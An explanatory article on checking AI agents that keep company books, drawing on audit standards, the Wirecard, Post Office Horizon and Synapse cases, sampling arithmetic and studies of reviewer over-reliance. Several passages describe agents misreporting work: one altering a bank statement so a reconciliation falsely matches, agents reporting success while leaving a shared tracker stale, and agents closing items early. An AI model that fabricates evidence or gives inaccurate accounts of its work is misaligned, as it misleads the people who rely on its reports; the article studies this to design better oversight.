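PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose which items to confirm, send the request directly to the bank and receive the reply directly from it. If the bank sends the reply to anyone else, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it directly, and must treat the request as unanswered if the bank doesn't. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature or the original request, is a warning sign. If an electronic service carries the messages, the auditor must check whether the company could override the service's controls, and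 can't use the service if so. The PCAOB wrote the standard after bringing enforcement cases against auditors who had failed to control the process (Federal Register, 2023).

A bank asked to confirm a stated balance may agree without looking. A blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may give more reliable evidence, but fewer recipients answer it. A checking program avoids this trade-off because a bank's or processor's software will answer an open query as readily as a closed one. The program should request every June payout and its amount rather than ask whether a payout of 9,710.00 exists. The open query would also reveal any payout that the agent had overlooked.

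For cash held by third parties, the PCAOB now lets auditors examine the bank's records directly instead of sending a confirmation letter. This is the closest parallel in auditing to a program with its own read-only login at the bank.

The German payments company Wirecard is the best-known case of false confirmations. It said it held 1.9 billion euros in trust accounts in Asia, which was about a quarter of its balance sheet (South China Morning Post, *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*). Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts in earlier years. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm where the money was and had evidence of "spurious balance confirmations" (Thomson, 2020, *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing*). Four days later, the management board said the balances probably did not exist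 (Wirecard, 2020, *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company*). The company collapsed that week.

The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself, instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about up to a billion euros that Wirecard claimed to have there. If so, EY failed to check the banks' own records, which would have shown the problem at any time. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY 500,000 euros and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

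Asking the banks directly would still have left some risk. BDO and BPI, the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money, denied having it, and BDO blamed a rogue employee who had forged its officers' signatures, according to Fortune (2020). An employee like that can send a forged letter from the bank's real address. When the amount is a quarter of the balance sheet, an auditor therefore has reason to check the bank's account system or telephone an officer whose number the auditor found independently.

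All the financial documents about these accounts turned out to be forgeries, and about 50,000 shareholders lost 24 billion euros, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022. He denies the charges and says that others diverted the proceeds of a real business. In September 2026, the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that this business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The verdict is expected on 14 January, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

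An agent can create a false match between the ledger and the bank statement without intending fraud. It might fetch the statement, fill in a missing line because it expects the payout to be there, and attach the altered statement to the reconciliation. The checker therefore has to read the bank's records through its own connection, even when nobody suspects the agent.

### When the ledger itself is wrong

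Nearly everything so far has treated the ledger as the authority for checking the agent's report. That is right for establishing what the ledger contains, but its entries can misstate what actually happened, and people have gone to prison because an organisation forgot this.

The Post Office, a state-owned company, runs Britain's post offices mostly through self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 it gave them an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. When a subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference and in many cases prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

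A fault that the High Court examined in 2019 shows how Horizon could report a loss when no money was missing. In 2015, a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash for a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland. When the screen didn't move on, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, a "shortfall" of £24,000. This resembles the double payout in the earlier sections, except that the software accepted the repeats and a person was blamed.

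A read-back would not have helped, because it would have accurately returned the £32,000 that Horizon held. Only the cash in the drawer, which existed separately from the system, tested whether that figure was right. The subpostmasters had this independent evidence, but the Post Office treated it as proof of their guilt.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its faults had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Because of this remote access, an entry in a branch's accounts was not reliable evidence that the subpostmaster had made it.

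In the first volume of its report (July 2025), the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, and found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. It also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. By June 2025, the government had paid about £1 billion in compensation to more than 7,300 people. Parliament took the unusual step of overturning convictions by statute in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, and a separate act covered Scotland.

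After the repeal of an older rule took effect in 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster who could see only the branch's own screens had little chance of producing such evidence. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on this presumption in January 2025.

A company that uses agents should trust the ledger over an agent's report about it, but not automatically over a bank statement, a cash count or an employee who says the figure is wrong. AS 1105 similarly requires auditors to do whatever work is necessary to resolve a conflict between evidence from two sources. The company should keep logs detailed enough to resolve such conflicts, let the people accountable for a difference see them, and correct the ledger with a new entry and a document that explains it. An agent shouldn't change the books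 to match either source until someone knows which one is wrong.

### Records that disagree about customers' money

In the Post Office cases, an organisation had two records and trusted the wrong one. At Synapse, an American financial technology company, the records disagreed and nobody could establish which was right.

Synapse connected savings and payment apps to banks. Customers saw a balance in their app, while one of several partner banks held the money, often in an account that pooled many customers' funds. Synapse's ledger recorded how much of each pool belonged to each customer. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and within weeks more than 100,000 people lost access to their money.

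The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported that June that customers were owed about $265 million while the banks held about $180 million, a shortfall of $85 million. Later estimates ranged from $65 million to $96 million. Federal deposit insurance didn't cover the shortfall because none of the banks had failed.

The banks' records were independent of Synapse's, so they could reveal a shortage in the total, but they weren't detailed enough to show how much belonged to each customer. Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends partly on its level of detail. A company that reconciles only the balance of its clearing account has the same weakness on a small scale. If the amounts of two payouts are swapped, the balance will still match the processor's total.

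The timing of the comparison mattered too. When two firms compare their records every day, any difference comes from a single day's transactions, and somebody who remembers them can usually explain it. A difference found after years of transfers, when one of the firms is bankrupt, may never be explained.

In September 2024, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks holding pooled accounts have records of each owner's balance and reconcile them every business day. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Synapse of failing to maintain adequate records of where customers' money was and to ensure that those records matched the banks' records.

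The United Kingdom has gone further and now requires daily reconciliation. Payment firms there must safeguard customers' money, which means keeping it apart from their own. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that payment firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 were missing an average of 65% of customers' funds. Its new rules, published as policy statement PS25/12 in August 2025, took effect on 7 May 2026. Firms must reconcile at least once every business day, except on days when the relevant markets are closed. They must also report to the FCA every month, and an external auditor examines their safeguarding every year unless the sums are very small.

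The rules separate two comparisons that an agent could easily confuse, since either could be reported as "reconciled". An internal reconciliation compares what the firm should be holding for customers with what its own records show it is holding. An external reconciliation compares the firm's records with the bank's. Suppose a firm owes customers £1,000,000 and its ledger shows £1,000,000 in the safeguarding account, but the bank shows £960,000. The internal reconciliation passes, and only the external one reveals the missing £40,000. If the firm had instead moved only £960,000 into the account and recorded it correctly, the external reconciliation would pass and the internal one would reveal the gap.

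### Two records fed from one source

A sceptic could object that most of these "independent" records aren't independent. Modern accounting software often creates the cash entry from the bank's own data feed, so comparing the ledger with the bank means comparing a copy with its original. The payout test has the same weakness, because the agent's amounts and the test's expected amounts both come from the processor's file.

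The objection is right and should change how a company designs its checks, but the comparison still has value. An agent that posts entries is mostly copying, and comparing a copy with its original finds mistakes in the copying, though not mistakes in the original. Independence therefore depends on the error. Two records are independent with respect to an error if it can't get into both.

Suppose the processor loses one June sale of 120.00. Its file shows sales of 9,880.00, a fee of 286.52 (2.9%) and a payout of 9,593.48, which the bank receives. The bank deposit and the agent's entry both match the file. Whether anyone notices the missing sale depends on how the company recorded its sales.

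| Source of the sales entry | Clearing account before the payout | Credit from the payout | Clearing account afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company's own order system | 10,000.00 debit | 9,880.00 | 120.00 debit |
| The processor's file | 9,880.00 debit | 9,880.00 | 0.00 |

In the first case, the 120.00 stays open until someone asks the processor about it. In the second, the account returns to zero and the money is lost, even though the company compared three records and they all agree. The bank's record doesn't help here because it shows only what the processor sent.

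To find out which comparisons use independent records, a company can trace each figure back through every feed and import and note where it was first recorded. For this payout, sales should trace back to the order system, fees to the processor's price list and the deposit to the bank. Two records with the same origin count as one. If a figure has only one origin, as with a fee the company can't recompute, the company should note this in the reconciliation, because a second copy wouldn't be an independent check.

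This also determines which systems the agent may change. It can read all of these sources, but if it can write to both the order system and the ledger, it can put the same error into both, and the 120.00 is hidden again. Reading the ledger back shows what it holds, but checking whether those entries are correct requires a record that originated elsewhere and that the agent has never been able to change.

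## How much to check and what to do with exceptions

A program can read the ledger after every entry for a fraction of a cent, but an accountant needs several minutes to open the documents behind one. A finance team has to decide which checks to run on every entry and where to spend people's time.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth running if it saves more than it costs:

p × d × L > c + f × r

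Here p is the share of entries that are wrong, d is the share of wrong entries that the check catches, and L is what the company saves by catching an error now instead of later. The cost of one check is c, the share of checks that end in a false alarm is f, and the cost of resolving a false alarm is r. The table applies the rule to a routine entry, with invented but plausible figures.

| | Read-back by a program | Review by an accountant |
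|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate (p) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 70% |
| Loss per missed error (L) | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $0.01 | $4.00 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 1% | 2% |
| Cost of a false alarm (r) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Expected saving per entry** | **$0.90** | **$0.70** |
| **Expected cost per entry** | **$0.06** | **$4.10** |

The read-back saves 15 times what it costs, so it should run on every write. The accountant's review loses $3.40 per entry. It breaks even when a missed error costs 4.10 / (0.005 × 0.7), or about $1,170, so the accountant should review entries where a mistake would cost more than that.

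If the read-back runs first, it removes 90% of the errors, and the accountant's break-even point rises to about $11,700. But the remaining errors are ones a program can't detect, such as a payment with the wrong accounting treatment. The team should estimate d for those errors alone, because an accountant who is good at spotting duplicates but weak on accounting treatment adds little after a read-back.

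Five of the read-back's six cents come from false alarms. In 10,000 entries with these figures, the program would raise about 45 true alarms and 100 false ones, so fewer than a third would be real. That could also lead staff to take alarms less seriously. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that practising auditors responded to red flags from data analysis with less professional scepticism when the tool had a higher false-alarm rate. Reducing f from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 45 true ones, giving staff a better reason to investigate each alarm.

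### Reviewers who trust the output

A detection rate of 70% may be generous for a person who reviews an agent's work. The best evidence from auditing concerns ordinary data-analysis tests, not AI. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners saw the results of a test on a company's sales. Most of the data looked consistent, but one part was a possible sign of fraud. Among participants told they had helped develop the test, 54% said it needed more work and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those told they had inherited the test from someone else.

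A third group inherited the test with a memo on how it was developed, and 34% of them followed up. The researchers conclude that the memo helps. But if the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between 26% and 34% could be due to chance, while the difference between 54% and 26% is too large for that. An accountant who reviews an agent's entries is in much the same position as the people who inherited the test.

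Research on accountants who use AI supports the same conclusion but gives no usable rate. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and studied transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used one company's AI software. Accountants tended to follow the software even when it suggested differing categories for uncertain transactions, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs it had flagged as uncertain.

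The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens make rejecting more work than approving, since approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports another experiment, in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

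People can also trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt that AI threatened the adequacy of their skills discounted good AI-based advice. And accountants who rely on AI may still do better work overall. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports a pilot experiment by Choi and Xie in which participants randomly assigned AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. So although over-reliance is a reason to doubt that a reviewer will catch the remaining errors, it doesn't imply that there will be more errors than without AI.

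A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting wrong draft entries in their queue and withdrawing them before anyone posts them. If a reviewer catches 28 of 40, the estimated rate is 70%, with a likely range of 55% to 82%. If the true rate were 26%, the review in the table would break even only when a missed error costs about $3,150. Requiring a review of everything doesn't solve this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a design proposal without data of its own, warns that mandatory verification can take up scarce time and become a formality.

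### How many entries to sample

When reviewing every entry costs too much, the team can review a random sample. Small samples are much less informative than they feel. If each entry has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that a sample of n entries contains no errors is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's entries contain a silent error, meaning one that neither the software nor the agent reports. A sample of 25 entries will contain no silent errors 88% of the time (0.995²⁵). A manager who checks 25 entries every month would usually go several months before seeing the first mistake, and might conclude that the agent makes none.

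To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the error rate is 0.5%, the team needs to check at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), or 598, entries. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a close estimate of 600. The same formula can be used to calculate which error rates a clean sample rules out. At 95% confidence, 25 clean entries rule out only error rates above 11.3%, while 598 rule out rates above 0.5%.

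The calculation assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the visible error rate is 0.35% and the sample has to grow to 855. In a small company, the sample can be a large part of the ledger. If a month has 1,000 entries and five are wrong, the team has to check 450 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The team can also use an agent's stated confidence, or a text classifier like Advani's, to choose entries for review. It should still draw part of the sample at random, because it can't estimate the overall error rate from entries chosen for looking suspicious.

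### Materiality and rare large errors

How many errors a company can tolerate depends on how large they are. An error is material if it could reasonably change a decision somebody makes using the accounts, such as whether to lend the company money. Auditors often start with a threshold, such as 5% of profit before tax, and then consider the nature of the error. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement.

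For a company with a profit of 400,000.00, the 5% starting point for materiality is 20,000.00. One missing processor fee of 290.00 is far below that, but 100 of them total 29,000.00. Materiality therefore applies to the total effect of the errors and would make a poor limit for individual entries. It also concerns the accounts as a whole, whereas a supplier who is owed 290.00 will want it regardless of the company's profit.

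Random sampling works well for frequent small errors because even a modest sample will contain some of them, and the team can estimate the total from those. It is a poor way to find a rare large error. Suppose one of 10,000 entries is a payment of 400,000.00 to the wrong bank account. A random sample of 598 entries has a 6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the team would have to check 9,500 entries.

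The simplest method is to check every entry above a set amount and sample the rest. Auditors also use monetary unit sampling, in which larger entries are more likely to be selected. If they select one unit of currency in every 50,000, they are certain to pick an entry for 400,000.00, while an entry for 290.00 has a 0.6% chance. This method relies on the recorded amounts, so it will probably miss a payment of 400,000.00 that the agent recorded as 400.00, and it can't select an entry that the agent never made. To find these errors, the team has to take a second sample from the bank statement and the processor's file and look for each item in the ledger.

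### Matching the check to the consequence

The loss from an error depends heavily on what the agent was doing, so a company can set its checks by type of action instead of estimating the loss for each entry.

| Action | What a mistake can do | Automatic check | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Put a wrong figure in a report or a later entry | Recompute any figure that somebody will rely on | Only if a decision depends on it |
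| Draft | Nothing until somebody approves it | Test the accounts, amounts and date | The approver reads it with its documents |
| Posting | Make balances wrong until someone corrects them | Full test of the ledger after every write | All large entries and a random sample |
| Payment that the company can recall | Send money to the wrong place for a time | Check payee, bank details, amount and duplicates before release, then read the bank's record | Approval above a low limit |
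| Irreversible transfer | Lose the money | The same checks before release | Approval by two people every time, with the bank details confirmed separately |

For the last two rows, the important checks have to happen before the action, because a read-back can show that the money went to the wrong account but can't return it. The company should also limit the total an agent can pay in a day, because many small payments could together exceed the limit for one large payment.

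*The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, an essay on rajiv.com, describes a similar approach. When an agent only reads and reports, its author checks whether the result is plausible. When this one deleted 474 files of notes, the author counted the deletions in the version history, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. The checks found no errors, but eight correct rows can rule out only error rates above about 31%. On the same night, eight other agents each converted a set of files and truthfully reported success, but none had updated the tracking document they shared. A company that runs one agent per legal entity has the same risk with entries between the entities, so it also needs to check the combined books.

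In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much more a run's outcome depends on actions that change something than on actions that only read information. They used airline and retail customer-service tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer state-changing actions it had than a correct solution, and did the same for read-only actions. State-changing actions made up about 14 to 18% of all steps.

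| Tasks | Fall in the odds of success per extra or missing state-changing action | Fall per extra or missing read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airline | 87–96% | 4–19% |
| Retail | 55–92% | 1–9% |

The ranges cover GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, a 75% chance of success would fall to about 28% with one extra or missing state-changing action, but only to 74% with one extra or missing read.

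Part of this difference arises because the benchmark grades the final database, so a read can cause a failure only by leading to a wrong write. The counts also miss actions with the wrong content, such as a refund for the wrong amount. The results support checking writes, but they don't show that reading errors are harmless. An agent that overlooks a document can post a well-formed entry with the wrong accounting treatment.

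Cuadron and colleagues then had the agent ask the customer to confirm each action that would change records. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, this raised the Qwen3 model's success rate from 58.0% to 68.7%. Reminding the agent of the company's rules before each such action raised it to 68.0%, and using both safeguards raised it to 78.7%. On retail tasks, either safeguard alone raised the rate from 66.9% to about 80%, but using both raised it to only 77.7%. With the complete system, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points on airline tasks and lost 1.3 on retail. An AI model played the customer, so these results don't show whether an accountant would still check each request carefully after dozens in a day. Confirmation also covers only what the agent intends to do, so the entries still have to be read back from the ledger afterwards.

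### Following an exception to its end

When a check fails, the team should first stop the problem from growing. For example, if the payout test finds two entries for the June payout, PO-0630, the team should block further attempts to post that payout, including automatic retries and scheduled jobs that look for unfinished work. Other payouts can continue unless they might have the same fault.

Next, the team should save the evidence before anyone changes it. For the payout, that means both journal entries, the ledger's audit log, the requests and their idempotency keys, the software's responses, the agent's transcript and report, and the model version. The team should also save the processor's file and the bank record as they stood when the check failed.

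Then someone has to find the cause. In this case, the log might show that the software posted the first entry at 10:00:05, and that the agent received a timeout at 10:00:30 and sent the payout again a second later with a new key. The team can then search for every other request that timed out that morning. If the team repairs only the payout that triggered the alarm, other duplicates may remain.

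An agent can help with this search but shouldn't be able to close its own exceptions. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors compared agents' working papers with reference papers by human auditors and found four recurring kinds of error, including a reluctance to leave items open and a tendency to stop searching too soon. For example, an agent might read a summary shipping schedule and conclude that the required detail wasn't available, even though the full shipping log contained it.

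Once the cause is clear, the accountant corrects the ledger with a reversing entry, which repeats the wrong entry with its debits and credits swapped. For the duplicate payout, the reversing entry debits the clearing account 10,000.00, credits cash 9,710.00 and credits processing fees 290.00. Its description should name the duplicate entry and the exception record.

| State of the ledger | Cash | Processing fees | Clearing account |
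|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Duplicate found | 19,420.00 | 580.00 | 10,000.00 credit |
| One reversing entry posted | 9,710.00 | 290.00 | 0.00 |
| Reversing entry posted twice by mistake | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10,000.00 debit |

Deleting the duplicate would produce the same balances as reversing it but would remove the evidence of what happened. If somebody has already used the wrong balance in a report or tax return, a later reader couldn't explain the difference. If June is still open, the accountant dates the reversal in June. If June is closed, the correction normally goes into July, unless the error is material enough to reopen the month or restate the accounts.

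An entry should be reversed only if it misstates what happened to the money. If an agent paid a supplier twice, cash left the bank twice, and reversing the entry for the second payment would make the books false. The ledger should instead show the second payment as money the supplier owes back, and someone has to recover it.

The last step is to read the ledger again, because a reversing entry can be lost or repeated like any other write. As the table's last row shows, two reversals leave the same balances as no payout. The team should confirm that the ledger contains the original entry, the duplicate and exactly one reversal, and that the balances are right. The team should close the exception and let the agent resume only after this check passes.

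The agent's history also needs attention at this point, because software often shortens or tidies it before the agent continues or another takes over. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when tidying hides a mistake that is still in the work. They stopped agents at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Two other models then continued from each point with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished items that they got right.

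| What the history contained | Items correct |
|---|---:|
| The original error, unchanged | 50.1% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The error and a note naming it and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| A false record that the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |

The wrong value was still in the grid in all four cases. The agents did worse with a history that looked clean than with one that showed the mistake. The comparison between the last two rows is inexact because the note and the false record differ in several ways besides honesty. For instance, the note came from the user and made clear that work remained. It also helped mostly with the item it named.

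A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues more closely resembles the payout case. They stopped agents after a successful change to AppWorld's databases and sometimes replaced the success message with a false failure message. When the change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs with the false message and 4% of runs with the true one. An agent that resumes with an old timeout in its history might post the payout again. The team should leave the error in the history and add a note with the duplicate's journal number, the reversal's number and the current state of the ledger.

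### Whether better models need fewer checks

As models improve, p falls and each check saves less. Below some error rate, a check costs more than it saves. With the figures from the first table, having an accountant review an entry with $200 at risk saves money only if more than 2.9% of entries are wrong. A company wastes money if it still reviews every routine entry by hand when its agent's error rate is well below that.

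Other checks are worth their cost at much lower error rates. The read-back is worth it until fewer than one entry in 3,000 is wrong. For a payment where a mistake would cost $20,000, even the accountant's review is worth it until the error rate falls below about one in 3,400. The cost rule therefore supports relaxing human review of routine postings long before it supports removing automatic read-backs or the approval of large payments.

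*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of checking. In one example, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking is then worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that rate, a better AI model makes the work faster, but just as many errors remain in the result because the reviewer spends less time checking as errors become rarer. The exact result depends on assumptions about how people search, but a finance team might buy a better model and see no improvement in its final books.

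Knowing the error rate is harder. By Lijo's calculation, it takes 352 clean drafts to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, and those drafts have to come from the same kind of task. Benchmark scores can't replace them. In Pakhomov and colleagues' original AppWorld runs, all 72 successful writes had taken effect in the database, but 72 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Even if the software stores every entry reliably, the agent may choose the wrong ones. In the grid task, 393 of the 1,074 runs that ended with "done" contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved.

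A company's measurements also apply only to the model version it tested. Newer versions are usually better overall but can be worse at a particular job. In the progress-report tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 Astra labelled finished tasks correctly much less often than GPT-5.5. If staff review 20 randomly chosen entries each working day, they need 30 working days to review 598 from a new version, and the developer may have released another by then. Changes to the agent's instructions or to the accounting software can also make the measurements out of date.

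The company can shorten the wait by running the new version on a copy of past months whose entries it has already confirmed. A program can compare the results with the known answers, so checking 600 test entries takes people little time. But old entries won't include new suppliers or fees, so the team should still review more than usual when the new version starts work on the live ledger.

The loss from a missed error can also rise when people check less, because errors stay in the books longer. According to ifa, an Australian trade publication, errors compounded in what appears to be Penrose's test of older models until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. An agent that misunderstands one rule can also repeat the mistake on every payout, so a missed error may cost as much as hundreds of wrong entries.

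In Lijo's model, a reviewer loses more time by being too trusting than by being too suspicious. In the example above, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to missed errors, compared with about 7 minutes for one who believes it is ten times too high. Lijo also tested AI reviewers on short briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, they checked seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. This was one experiment by an independent researcher, with no human reviewers, but it is a reason not to tell an AI reviewer that the new model rarely makes mistakes.

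A reasonable policy is to reduce human review for one type of entry at a time, after enough clean results from the company's own ledger. The team should return to full review after a silent error or a change of model version, until it has new measurements. The automatic read-back should stay on throughout because it uses few resources and supplies many of the results the team needs to decide how much to review.
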